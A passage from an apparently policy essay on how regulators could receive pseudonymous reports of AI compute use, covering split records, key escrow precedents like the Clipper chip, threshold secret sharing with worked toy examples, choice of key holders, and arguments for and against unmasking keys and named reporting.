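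check value = H(reference number, r)

H is a one-way formula, so nobody can recover the input from the result. If both institutions looked up the same reference number in the same case, their logs would contain the same check value. An auditor could then spot a logged look-up that no order covered, or a name that came from a different entry than the one the order allowed. The auditor would not see the reference number or the name.

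Matching check values can't show whether an authority chose its targets fairly. Someone would have to see names to notice that the authority had unmasked only a favoured company's competitors. A judge could open a random sample of cases for the auditor, which would limit how many names any one person learned.

### When is a state-held record defensible?

He and colleagues propose a test for whether the state should hold the power to identify people in this way. The people or companies concerned must have more to fear from private firms than from the state, courts must credibly constrain the authority that does the tracing, and the actions in question must have legal consequences. If the courts provide no real constraint, the paper's advice is "do not deploy escrow here". The authors decline to say whether China passes the test, and leave that to a separate legal analysis.

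China probably fails the test because its courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party. In 2017 the president of the country's highest court publicly rejected judicial independence as a Western idea. Requiring a second order adds little protection if no court can refuse it. American courts are far more independent, but an agency can often get a cloud customer's name by subpoena without going to a court. A split record in the United States would pass the test more convincingly if Congress required a judge's order before either institution disclosed its half.

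Comparing the threats from private firms and the state is harder, because different customers have different fears. An American start-up may worry most that its cloud provider will use what it knows to compete with it. A Chinese-owned company that rents chips in Malaysia probably worries more about the US government. A single answer would be wrong for some of the 300 customers in the invented example. The threats can also combine, as when an official passes a customer's name to a competitor.

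The test is still useful because it requires a government to state which danger it is guarding against. It would be stronger if it defined a credible constraint. Possible evidence of one includes how often courts refuse or change requests, and whether they have ever ruled against the tracing authority in a case that mattered to the government.

### The Clipper chip

In the 1990s, the United States tried to divide a secret between two agencies. The Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls, but the government could decrypt them during authorised wiretaps. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the plan was meant to make calls more secure and private while meeting "the legitimate needs of law enforcement".

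Each chip had its own key of 80 binary digits, which the government split into two random-looking numbers:

chip key = K1 XOR K2

XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Someone with only K1 would know nothing about the key, because every possible key would remain equally likely. Each Clipper half therefore revealed less than either of the two Chinese files, which are informative on their own.

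The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, would hold one number, and a Treasury office would hold the other. Every encrypted call carried the chip's serial number in a form investigators could read. They would send the serial number to both agencies with proof of their legal authority, then combine the two numbers they received.

Both agencies answered to the president, so splitting the key protected it from a thief or a dishonest clerk at one agency but not from an administration that controlled both. Officials later considered escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments, perhaps for this reason.

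The government published Clipper as a voluntary standard in the Federal Register in February 1994. That year the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data that investigators needed and still use the chip's encryption. The online Crypto Museum records that the project was defunct by 1996 and that only one product, an AT&T telephone encryptor, ever contained the chip. So few people used Clipper that its history can't show whether the two departments would have refused improper requests.

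### Certificates for connected cars

The American security system for connected cars divides knowledge to prevent anyone from tracking a car. Cars broadcast their position and speed about ten times a second to help prevent collisions. Each message carries a digital signature and a certificate so that other cars can trust it. A car that always used the same certificate could be tracked, so the system gives each car around 20 a week and has it switch between them.

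A registration authority knows which car is asking for certificates, but can't read them. A certificate authority makes them without knowing which car they are for, because the registration authority mixes requests from many cars. Two linkage authorities each generate a secret number for the car and update it regularly with a one-way formula. Each certificate contains a value that depends on both numbers:

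linkage value = f(a, j) XOR f(b, j)

Here a and b are the two authorities' current numbers, j is the certificate's position in that period's batch, and f is a scrambling formula. One authority's number alone is not enough to tell which certificates belong to the same car.

If a car sends false warnings, an office that handles misbehaviour asks the certificate and registration authorities to trace the certificate to the right pair of secret numbers. The linkage authorities then release the current numbers, and other cars use them to recognise and ignore the offender's later certificates without anyone needing to learn the owner's name. Because the formula is one-way, nobody can work out the earlier numbers, so the car's past journeys remain private.

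The design calls for separate organisations to run these authorities, but it was never used across the national fleet it was meant for. In January 2017 the US government proposed requiring the radios in new cars, and formally withdrew the proposal in 2023. Pilot projects have used the system, but they were too small to test whether the organisations would stay independent under pressure.

In the Chinese system, SIC can block all of a person's agents without knowing who she is, if an authorised government agency formally requests it. The rules don't yet settle which agencies qualify or how a person could appeal, according to He and colleagues. A compute regulator could similarly order a pause in customer 217's computing, without learning the customer's name, until the customer explained its tenfold growth. The custodian would pass the order to the provider. A pause could cost a cloud customer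 millions of dollars, so it should need at least as much outside approval as an unmasking.

### The request for customer 217

A cloud provider could hold one half of the record and an independent custodian the other. The provider would give each large customer a random reference number, encrypt the customer's computing figures so that only the regulator could read them, and send them to the custodian under that number. The custodian would replace the number with a code, such as "217", and forward the report to the regulator. The custodian wouldn't know the customer's name or be able to read the figures, and the provider wouldn't know the code.

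Suppose the law requires a judge's approval, the court takes as long as in the earlier example, and each institution has one day to answer:

1. On day 9, the judge signs an order to unmask customer 217.
2. On day 10, the custodian checks the order, finds the reference number and sends both to the provider.
3. On day 11, the provider checks the order, looks up the reference number and sends the name to the regulator. The custodian and the provider have each logged the case number and the check value.

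The regulator would have 19 of its 30 days left. If the custodian and the provider each took the 10 days that the EU's e-Evidence Regulation allows, the name would arrive on day 29. Either can delay an honest request, so short deadlines matter more than they would if one institution held the whole record.

The best reason for the split is that the custodian's file contains no names. A thief who broke into it would get only 300 reference numbers, so adding the custodian wouldn't raise the expected loss above 15 names a year, the figure when the providers alone keep the records.

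The provider knows both who the customer is and how much computing it uses, which makes this split weaker than the Chinese one. The regulator could bypass the custodian by asking all six providers which customer's computing grew tenfold in two months. The Chinese ministry couldn't answer a question like that, because it never sees the agents. A compute-reporting law would have to forbid the regulator from identifying customers by description, and require providers to report any attempt to the auditor. The provider would still learn which of its customers the regulator was investigating.

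A company register could take the provider's place in the trace. It would give every company a reference number, whether or not the company rented chips, and each provider would use that number in its reports. A customer would have the same number at every provider, so the custodian could issue one code for all of that customer's accounts. The provider wouldn't learn that the customer had been unmasked. A thief who copied the register's file would get a list of perhaps millions of companies, but couldn't tell from it which ones trained AI models.

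This would be easier in Britain, which has a national company register, than in the United States, where states register companies. Foreign customers would need a separate list, which might be short enough to reveal who the large ones were. The register and the custodian would also be public bodies, so a government that controlled both could unmask any customer without a private company noticing. If the provider holds one half, at least one institution outside the government sees every order to unmask a customer.

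## The key is split by threshold secret sharing

If either agency in the Clipper plan had lost its half of a key, investigators could not have decrypted the calls. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key so that only some of the pieces are needed to use it. For example, a key can be split into five pieces, called shares, so that any three recover the key but two reveal nothing about it. This is a 3-of-5 threshold scheme, or k-of-n in general. For compute reports, a registry office would store the 300 identity records in encrypted form, and five institutions would each hold one share of the decryption key.

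### A small example

Two points determine a straight line, but many lines pass through a single point. Shamir's method uses this fact. Suppose the key is the number 11, and any two of three holders should be able to use it. Someone picks a random slope, say 5, and writes down the line

f(x) = 11 + 5x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means dividing by 17 and keeping only the remainder, so every result is a whole number from 0 to 16. Each holder gets the height of the line at one point:

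- The first holder gets f(1) = 16.
- The second gets f(2) = 21, which leaves 4.
- The third gets f(3) = 26, which leaves 9.

The key is the height at x = 0, which nobody gets.

Now suppose the first and third holders combine their shares. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the line goes from 16 to 9, a change of −7, which is the same as 10 modulo 17. Half of that is the slope, 5. One step back from 16 gives 16 − 5 = 11, the key. They can get the same answer by multiplying each share by a fixed weight:

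10 × 16 + 8 × 9 = 232 = 13 × 17 + 11

The weights 10 and 8 depend only on which two holders take part, so they needn't be secret.

On her own, the first holder knows only that the line passes through 16 at x = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would be 16, and if it were 3, the slope would be 13. Each of the 17 possible keys has exactly one slope that fits, and the slope was random, so her share leaves all 17 equally likely, however fast her computer is. A scheme that requires three holders instead of two replaces the line with a curve that has an x² term, which takes three points to determine. Real systems replace 17 with a prime number dozens of digits long.

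### Using the key without putting it together

If three holders combined their shares on one computer to decrypt customer 217's entry, that computer would contain the whole key, which opens all 300 entries. Anyone who copied the key could decrypt any entry without the holders.

An early version of Estonia's internet voting system had a similar weakness. *REACTIVE*, a study of election key holders by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, describes a single key inside a secure device that worked only after enough officials had inserted their tokens. The secrecy of the votes depended on that one device, however many officials took part.

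Threshold decryption avoids this. Each holder applies her share to one encrypted record and passes on a partial result, and nobody ever assembles the key. ElGamal encryption, which most electronic voting systems use, works this way. Here is a toy version with the key 11, in which all results are modulo 103:

public key = 8^11 = 23

Everybody may know the 23. With numbers of realistic size, nobody could feasibly work back from it to the 11. To encrypt customer 217's name, coded here as the number 5, the provider picks a random number, say 2, and sends the registry office two values:

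- first value = 8^2 = 64
- second value = 5 × 23^2 = 5 × 14 = 70

The 14 masks the name. Since 23 is 8^11, the mask is also equal to 64^11, so anyone with the key could calculate it from the first value. The first and third holders can do so together without revealing their shares:

1. The first holder raises 64 to the power of her share and gets 64^16 = 66.
2. The third holder does the same and gets 64^9 = 8.
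3. The regulator combines the two results, using the earlier weights as powers: 66^10 × 8^8 = 14.
4. It divides 70 by 14 and gets 5, the name.

Nobody has calculated 11 in the process. The entry for customer 218 uses a different random number and therefore a different mask, so the partial results for 217 don't help open it. If each holder sends her result to the regulator over a secure channel, the holders don't learn the name either. Because encryption needs only the public key, providers can register new customers without involving the holders.

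### Making and renewing the shares

In the example, whoever chose the 11 knew the key. The holders can do without that person by creating the key jointly. Each holder draws her own random line and sends every other holder one point on it. Suppose the three lines are 4 + x, 9 + 7x and 15 + 14x. They add up to 28 + 22x, which is 11 + 5x modulo 17. The first holder adds the heights of the three lines at x = 1, which are 5, 16 and 12 modulo 17, and gets 33, which is 16 modulo 17. She has the same share as before, but nobody has seen the 11.

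Generating the shared key is easy to get wrong. Benaloh and colleagues found that one published election protocol let a dishonest holder take control of the key if fewer than k honest holders were checking the figures. She would wait for the others to publish their contributions, then choose hers so that the combined public key was one whose secret she already knew. The honest holders' checks would all pass. The protocol can prevent this by requiring each holder to prove that she knows the secret behind her own contribution, without revealing it.

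Holders can also renew their shares without changing the key. They add a random line that passes through zero, such as 3x, to the existing one. The shares 16, 4 and 9 become 2, 10 and 1, and the key is still 11. Someone who stole the first holder's old share and the third holder's new one would calculate 10 × 16 + 8 × 1 = 168, which leaves a remainder of 15, the wrong key. A thief therefore has to collect enough shares between two renewals. This works only if the holders destroy their old shares, including the copies on backup disks. The public key doesn't change, so nobody has to encrypt the records again.

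The other holders can exclude one in much the same way, by renewing their shares without her. The number of shares needed stays the same, so a 3-of-5 scheme becomes 3-of-4. If a president dismissed the heads of two institutions and had them excluded, all three remaining holders would have to agree to each unmasking. The president alone couldn't add two loyal replacements, because making a share for a new holder takes the cooperation of at least three existing ones.

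### Codes that no single office can work out

Threshold secret sharing can also protect the secret number that providers might use to turn company registration numbers into shared codes. A single person holding that number could unmask every customer by computing the code for every company in the register.

Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, faced a similar problem. They designed a system that stores accusations of misconduct and reveals them only when enough people have accused the same person. It has to match accusations without any one operator being able to read them, so the operators share the secret in the matching formula. Adapted to compute reports, the formula would be

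code = H(x)^s

where x is the registration number, H is a one-way scrambling formula and s is the shared secret. The provider would disguise H(x), get partial results from three holders, combine them and remove the disguise. The holders wouldn't learn which company it was. Nobody could run a million companies through the formula without making a million requests to at least three holders, who would notice.

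A dishonest provider could still ask for the code of a particular company that isn't its customer. An accomplice at the regulator could then look up that code in the reports and see how much computing the company used. Arun and colleagues describe the equivalent attack on an earlier design for accusations, and address it by tying every request to the requester's identity. A compute law could require the provider to attach an encrypted copy of its signed contract with the customer, for an auditor to check later.

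### How many holders, and how many must agree

A higher threshold makes theft harder, but also makes it more likely that an honest request goes unanswered. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 5% chance each year of losing her share to a thief or misusing it, and that these events are independent. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the key falls if this happens to at least three holders in the same year, before they renew their shares:

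- exactly three: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.00113
- exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.00003
- all five: 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The total is about 0.12%.

Suppose also that each holder is unavailable 5% of the time because of illness, a broken device or a lost share. If all five must answer, a request fails about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). If three are enough, a request fails only when at least three are unavailable, which again happens about 0.12% of the time.

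Real holders aren't independent. One software flaw or a single government order could defeat all five, and such an event is a common cause. If it has a 1% chance each year, again an invented figure, the risk to the 3-of-5 key becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116 = 0.0111, or about 1.1%

| Holders who must agree | Key compromised in a year | Request goes unanswered | Key compromised, with a 1% common cause |
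|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 3.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% | 1.0% |

Because of the common cause, requiring all five holders to agree instead of three hardly improves security, and it leaves nearly a quarter of requests unanswered. Without the common cause, each additional holder who must agree would make the key much safer. Halving the probability of the common cause to 0.5% would reduce the 3-of-5 risk to about 0.6%, which is lower than any threshold can achieve while that probability stays at 1%. Lawmakers should therefore worry less about the exact threshold than about how different the holders are from one another.

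A thief who has the key also needs the encrypted file. If the registry office has the same 5% yearly chance of a break-in as before, independent of whether the key is stolen, the probability that thieves get both in the same year is about 0.06%. The central copy then adds about 0.2 stolen names a year to the 15 that thieves would take from the providers anyway, whereas a readable list would add about 14. The true risk from the encrypted copy is higher, because a thief can keep a stolen file for years and wait for the key.

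### Who should hold the shares

The closest existing design comes from blockchain payments. *VeilAudit* (Qiao, Dong and Gondal, 2025) would encrypt each user's identity under a public key and split the matching private key among the members of a committee, for example a court, a regulator and the organisation that runs the payment project. An auditor can tell that two payments came from the same user, but only the committee can reveal the user's identity, after seeing evidence and voting. The system logs each step.

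Arun and colleagues want their operators to have independent interests and to span different administrative, political and geographic domains, so that one adversary is unlikely to reach a majority of them at once. Several kinds of institution could hold a share of the compute key, and each has its drawbacks:

- A court has experience of weighing evidence and, in many countries, judges whom the government can't dismiss, but it may be slow.
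- The regulator would almost always agree to its own requests. If it holds one of five shares, it really needs only two of the other four holders to agree. Its share still protects customers from a group of outsiders who try to unmask somebody without it, though not if there are three of them.
- An independent public body could review requests full time, as Britain's communications-data office does, but the government usually controls its budget.
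- An industry body would understand the computing figures and has a reason to resist careless requests. If cloud providers run it, they might warn a partner that the regulator is asking questions.
- A civil-society group, such as a digital-rights organisation or a university, would be hard for the government to direct. It may have little money for security or for staff who can answer at night.
- A foreign partner is outside the reach of domestic orders and subpoenas. It would also see the evidence behind each request, which might concern a defence contractor.

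The interests of the institutions holding the shares matter more than their names. If the five holders were the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the Justice Department, the Pentagon and the regulator, a president could order all of them to take part. The 0.12% in the table would then no longer apply, because a single decision could produce all five partial results.

A sensible rule would bar anyone from controlling enough holders to unmask a customer or to block an unmasking. In a 3-of-5 scheme, either takes three holders, so one government should direct at most two. A court counts as a separate holder only if its judges can safely refuse the government.

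A legislature could still get around this rule by passing a law that compels every holder in the country. One foreign holder wouldn't prevent that, because the four domestic holders would be enough to rebuild the key. It would take three foreign holders, and few governments would let foreigners decide whether they may investigate a company. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler (2019) accept a similar limit in *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner*, which proposes that courts, government agencies, civil rights watchdogs and universities jointly approve police requests to unlock seized phones. They concede that their scheme needs a country where people have some trust in independent institutions, and that it may be infeasible under a totalitarian government.

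*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) considers hardware controls that could slow down or disable AI chips whose owners break the rules. Because a government could use the same controls to suppress a competitor or block legitimate research, Gomes argues that no government, vendor or regulator should have sole authority over them. Several parties would have to sign each order, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. Civil-society organisations would have formal seats, access to the logs and the right to challenge decisions before an independent body.

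*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people affected by an AI agent should decide how much computing it may use. A digitally signed licence would enforce their decision on the chip. But the chip obeys any licence with a valid signature, whatever the people decided, so whoever holds the signing key has the real authority. The paper calls custody of that key "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail". The same applies to unmasking customers. A law might say that a court decides, but if the regulator and two friendly agencies hold three of the five shares, they can unmask a customer without the court's approval.

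Both papers explain why the power should be divided, but they offer little evidence on how well the division would withstand pressure, and neither tests whether a real committee would refuse a powerful government.

### Giving the court a veto

Lawmakers who want a judge to approve every unmasking can build that requirement into how the key is split. The holders would split the key into two numbers that add up to it. The court would get one, and the other four institutions would share the second in a 2-of-4 scheme. Decryption would then need the court and any two of the other institutions.

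With the same invented inputs and no common cause, the chance that the key is compromised in a year is 0.05 (the court is compromised) × 0.014 (at least two of the four other holders are compromised), or about 0.07%. This is slightly safer than 3-of-5, but requests now fail whenever the court is unavailable, so about 5% fail instead of 0.12%. The court could reduce this by keeping a second copy of its number in another building, but that would give a thief a second place to find it.

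### Holders who only press buttons

Elections offer the best evidence of how people behave when they hold shares of a key, because officials have used split keys to protect votes for years. Benaloh and colleagues doubt that anyone would notice if the election authority asked for an extra decryption. They report that the people who hold the shares, called trustees, rarely understand their responsibilities and typically all run identical software on equipment that somebody else gave them.

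In Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens served as trustees for a trial in the 2022 general election. They used devices with software already installed and unlocked them with their fingerprints. Afterwards, the devices and thumb drives containing copies of the keys went into safes that the election administrator controlled. The administrator therefore had physical custody of everything needed to decrypt the votes. Little was at stake, since voters cast only 113 ballots and nobody recorded which ballot came from which voter.

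The Swiss Post voting system is designed much more carefully. Swiss Post holds four keys on machines with four different operating systems, so a flaw in one operating system shouldn't expose them all. Expert teams run the machines, but all the teams appear to work under Swiss Post's authority. The cantons that organise the elections generate further keys. These may provide more independence than the four operating systems, although Benaloh and colleagues could not establish who supplies the cantons' software.

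Organisers also have a reason to weaken the split. If a trustee loses a share and the election fails, the public will mostly blame the organiser and its technology supplier, so they may be tempted to keep copies of every share. A compute regulator would feel the same temptation the first time a request went unanswered. The law should forbid anyone from keeping copies of more than one holder's share, and each holder should choose its own equipment and have its own experts inspect the software.

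Benaloh and colleagues suggest giving the shares to secure chips in several machines instead of to people. The chips would decrypt whatever the administrator asked for and sign a record of each decryption, which outsiders could check afterwards. That suits an election, where the key's only proper use is to count the votes, but it suits unmasking less well because somebody has to judge whether the reasons for identifying customer 217 are good enough. A chip could protect a holder's share from theft, but a person would still have to decide whether to use the share.

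### A lost key and a false display

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) was unable to decrypt the results of its election for three directors and four officers (IACR, 2025). Three trustees each held part of the key, and all three had to take part in the decryption. One of them, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his part, so the association had to nullify the election (Schneier on Security, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*).

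The association had deliberately required all three trustees to take part, so that no two could collude to read the votes. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers evidently thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The association immediately started a new election and changed the rule so that two of the three trustees are enough. According to DIGIT, it also replaced the trustee and promised clearer written procedures. With the invented 5% figure, the change reduces the chance of an unanswered request from about 14% to 0.7%, but it also allows two dishonest trustees to read the votes.

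A lost share would do less damage in a compute scheme than it did in the IACR's election. The votes existed only in encrypted form, whereas cloud providers keep their customers' names for billing. If the holders could no longer use the key, they could create another, and the providers could encrypt the 300 records again. This might take weeks, though, and the regulator has about 30 days to identify customer 217.

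The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit had the opposite problem in February 2025, when thieves stole about $1.5 billion. Several people had to approve a transfer, and they approved the one that led to the theft because the thieves had tampered with the software that displayed what was being signed. The approvers saw a routine transfer but authorised a different operation. Requiring more approvers wouldn't have helped if they had all relied on the same display.

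Holders of the compute key could be fooled in the same way. Their screens might show a court order for customer 217 while the entry they were decrypting belonged to customer 88. To prevent this, the order should contain a digital fingerprint of the exact encrypted entry, a short number that changes if anyone alters or swaps the entry. Each holder would calculate the fingerprint on a separate device, preferably with software from a different supplier, and compare it with the one in the order.

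### The request for customer 217

Suppose a court, the regulator, an independent public body, a digital-rights group and a foreign partner hold the five shares, and any three are enough. The registry office stores the encrypted file. The unmasking could go like this:

1. By day 3, the regulator sends all five holders the code, the computing figures, its reasons and the encrypted entry with its fingerprint.
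2. Each holder reviews the request separately. Those who agree check the fingerprint, calculate a partial result and send it to the regulator, with a proof that they calculated it correctly.
3. When the regulator has three valid results, its computer combines them and decrypts the name.
4. The regulator tells the holders that it has the name, but not what it is. The customer learns of the unmasking after a fixed period.

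The waiting time depends on the third-fastest holder. If the five holders took 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 days to review the request, the name would arrive on day 11, leaving the regulator 19 of its 30 days. If all five had to agree, it would arrive on day 23, leaving seven days. If they reviewed the request one after another, the three fastest would take 18 days and all five would take 50, so the law should require holders to review requests at the same time.

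In an emergency, three holders must respond within hours. If the digital-rights group and the foreign partner are closed for the night, the other three must all respond, and the chance of failure rises to about 14%. Each holder therefore needs a duty officer, and small organisations would need public money to pay for one.

No single theft exposes any names from the central copy. The providers' own lists are no safer than before, and the law would still have to stop the regulator from getting names directly from the providers.

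One or two holders can't decrypt anything on their own. Three holders who conspired and had a copy of the encrypted file could decrypt every entry without the other two finding out, because holders who don't take part get no record of the decryption. The registry office should therefore keep the file to itself, release one entry at a time and notify all five holders of each release.

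## The views that reject an unmasking key

In every arrangement so far, the regulator sees codes and somebody can turn a code into a name. Cryptographers have long argued against giving governments a key to encrypted data, and much of their reasoning would also rule out an unmasking key. Other critics would drop the codes and have large AI developers report under their own names, as other regulated companies do.

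### The argument against any key

In the 1990s the US government wanted encryption products to include "key recovery", which would let investigators decrypt messages and files without the owner's knowledge. The Clipper chip was an early attempt. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) concluded that such systems would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than ordinary encryption. Nearly 20 years later the FBI director and the British prime minister asked for similar access, and *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) argued that the damage would be even greater than in the 1990s.

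Giving investigators access makes a system more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. Under the American rules of 1997, a recovery centre had two hours to answer a request, day or night. It had to confirm that the officer was genuine, in a country with more than 17,000 law-enforcement organisations. It also had to check the court order, find the right key, hand it over securely and record what it had done. Even the Clipper system, which the National Security Agency designed, had flaws.

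The stored keys would also attract thieves, because one theft could expose many people. Forward secrecy can limit such damage by using a new key for each conversation and destroying it afterwards, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. A recovery key has to keep working for years, so old messages stay at risk. In 1997 Abelson and colleagues said that splitting the key among several holders would not solve this. Splitting it in two would at least double the holders' costs, and the system that put the pieces together would become a new weak point.

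Abelson and colleagues suggested in 2015 that jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle. If the United States can demand access, so can Britain and China. A British company whose messaging app has users in China would have to decide whether to obey the Chinese government too.

### The dispute over Apple's backups

Apple normally keeps a copy of the keys to customers' iCloud backups, so it can help someone who loses a phone and can also answer a warrant. With an option called Advanced Data Protection, only the customer has the keys. Computer Weekly's *Apple's appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK's encryption 'backdoor'* explains that Apple can then tell the police truthfully that it cannot carry out the warrant.

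Around January 2025, Britain's Home Office served Apple with a technical capability notice, which orders a company to maintain the ability to comply with future warrants. A judicial commissioner must approve such a notice, and the company generally may not reveal it. Computer Weekly reported that, according to a court document based on "assumed facts", the order covered all data that customers anywhere in the world stored on iCloud, including data not protected by Apple's optional end-to-end encryption.

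Apple withdrew the option from Britain in February 2025 rather than build a way around it. The government later dropped the worldwide demand after American objections and reportedly issued a new one for British users only, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said the limit "doesn't make it any better" (EFF, 2025). The tribunal that hears complaints about British surveillance dismissed Apple's first appeal (Computer Weekly, *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*), and Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026.

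In November 2026 the tribunal rejected the government's claim that admitting the order's existence would harm national security. It has not yet decided whether the order is lawful. The tribunal also issued sealed rulings, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. The final hearing should take place in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order*. British customers still can't use the option.

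The dispute supports the warning about jurisdiction, because a British order sought the data of people in other countries and the US government objected. It provides no evidence about whether thieves would exploit such access, since Apple says it has never built any. British customers who wanted the stronger protection now have to use the standard service, for which Apple holds the keys.

### What changes when the secret is a name

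A cloud customer's name is like a standard iCloud backup in that the provider usually already has it. Forward secrecy doesn't apply, because a provider can't destroy a customer's name after each job and still send bills. In the invented example, a stolen unmasking key would expose the names of 300 customers, but the thief couldn't use it to read their code or forge their messages.

In 2015 Abelson and colleagues discussed such records separately from the content of messages. They noted that police had long obtained telephone records by subpoena, because telephone companies keep them for their own purposes. They accepted that storing spare keys works "tolerably well" within a company or a well-regulated industry in one jurisdiction. A bank, for example, may keep the keys to its employees' laptops. They saw the difficulty in extending the practice worldwide.

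The 1997 study expected hundreds of billions of recoverable keys. A compute-reporting scheme with six providers and one regulator would be tiny by comparison. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) wrote in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* that small recovery systems were "not difficult" to design and build.

The regulator also has more time than the police would, with about 30 days to identify customer 217. According to the 2015 paper, security engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but police demands for rapid access make this impractical. Thirty days is enough for either precaution. Threshold decryption also resolves part of the 1997 objection to split keys, because nobody ever assembles the whole key.

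American law may also treat the two kinds of access differently, because a provider can hand over a name without writing software to decrypt customers' data. Lu thinks that forcing a provider to write such software would probably violate the First Amendment, because courts have recognised some computer code as speech. A similar question arose in 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way before the courts could settle the question.

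Wagner, Matzutt and Henze (2026), in *SELDOM*, apply the same distinction to an anonymity network, which hides who is visiting a website by passing the traffic through several computers. Their design works like this:

1. An authority certifies the user's internet address.
2. The last computer in the chain stores that address in encrypted form, without being able to read it.
3. Police who see suspicious traffic ask a group of independent institutions to identify the user.
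4. If the group agrees, its members jointly decrypt the address and reveal it only to the police. The public can see the request and the reasons after a delay.

A user's encrypted connection to the website stays encrypted. In tests, the design added hardly any delay for users, so storing identities without opening content seems technically workable. The tests couldn't show whether the institutions would refuse an improper request.

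Wagner and colleagues argue that an identified user loses only the anonymity the network had provided. A compute customer would lose more, because the regulator could connect the name to months of computing figures that it would have only because of the reporting scheme.

### The objections that remain

An unencrypted central list of names is still worth stealing, though much less valuable than a key to everyone's messages. Secret access also stops people from watching over their own data, which the 1997 paper describes as the first defence against misuse. Telling customers afterwards would restore some of that defence.

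The worry that unmasking customers for one government sets a precedent for others also remains strong. If a Japanese company rents chips in Malaysia from an American provider, all three countries might claim a right to know the company's name. A provider that has a fast procedure for one government can't tell the others that complying is technically impossible.

A regulator could still learn customers' names without a key. Suppose each provider reported under random codes and destroyed the list linking those codes to customers. If the regulator then asked who had rented 6,000 chips for 28 days, the provider could find the answer in its billing records. Opponents of a key who want names kept secret would therefore also need limits on subpoenas for those records, or a rule that providers report only totals.

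To win the argument for compute reports, opponents of a key would have to show that an unmasking procedure adds a serious danger beyond the one providers' own records already create, and that regulators could manage with totals, yes-or-no answers and forwarded letters. In 1998 Abelson and colleagues put the burden of proof on the people who want a key. By that standard, supporters would have to identify investigations that couldn't be done with an ordinary subpoena. The best candidates are probably investigations of customers who spread their work over several providers, since no single provider can see the whole job.

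### When the provider doesn't know the customer

Some cloud customers rent through a reseller, a company that leases chips from a large provider and rents them out. If a reseller leases 6,000 chips and divides them among 20 customers, the provider's report may show one large customer. If a developer rents 2,000 chips from each of three resellers, its name may not appear in any provider's records. Unmasking would reveal only the resellers' names, so the regulator would have to question each of them.

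Other customers might pay in cryptocurrency and give only an email address. A law that made providers and resellers identify all these customers would create records that don't exist today, much as the British order would give Apple access it doesn't have. The cryptographers' objections regain much of their force here. Many small resellers would have to check customers' identities and protect the records, perhaps with little money for security.

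A high threshold would limit the problem. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 60,000 H100s for 90 days costs about $259 million:

60,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours × $2 = $259 million

Few buyers could spend that much anonymously. But those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Reaching the lower threshold of 10^24 that Seferis and Fist suggest would therefore cost only about $1.6 million, which some customers might pay through a reseller or in cryptocurrency.

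Identity checks would also miss some malicious customers. Lu notes that these customers could use stolen credentials or buy access to an account that someone else had verified.

### The case for reporting by name

Supporters of named reporting can point to precedents in other industries. Banks report their finances to regulators under their own names, and American factories do the same for the toxic chemicals they release. The European Union's AI Act already applies this approach to AI developers. A company whose model reaches the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the Commission must publish a list of such models.

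If the provider reported customer 217 by name, the regulator could call the company the same day. With a code, unmasking could take from a few hours to a few weeks, depending on the arrangement. Named reporting would also save the cost of the custodian, the auditors and the officers on call at night.

Codes also make ordinary checks harder. A regulator that knows customers' names can compare each developer's declared training runs with that company's computing. If 20 developers have declared runs and the regulator sees only codes for 300 customers, it has to guess from dates and sizes which customer made which declaration. Developers could quote their codes in their declarations, but that would unmask them.

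Named declarations alone wouldn't be enough, because a developer with something to hide might not file one. The regulator would still need the providers' reports to find that developer. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether those reports should also include names.

### Recognising a customer by the size of its job

Suppose a leaked report describes a job that used 60,000 chips for 90 days at a named provider. Knowing the provider narrows the possible customers from 300 to 50. If only two of those could afford so many chips, and one of them releases a large new model a few months later, a reader can make a good guess at the customer's identity without a key.

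A spy or a competitor can act on a good guess, but a regulator usually needs a confirmed name before it can issue an order or impose a fine. Pseudonyms for the largest customers may therefore hinder regulators more than the spies and competitors they are meant to guard against.

Exact figures make the customer easier to recognise. Providers could disguise the jobs by reporting ranges instead, but the regulator would find these harder to add up. If a provider reported 20 jobs of between 10^24 and 10^25 operations each, the total could be anything from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the regulator couldn't tell whether the customer had passed 10^26.

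### Who would still want a pseudonym

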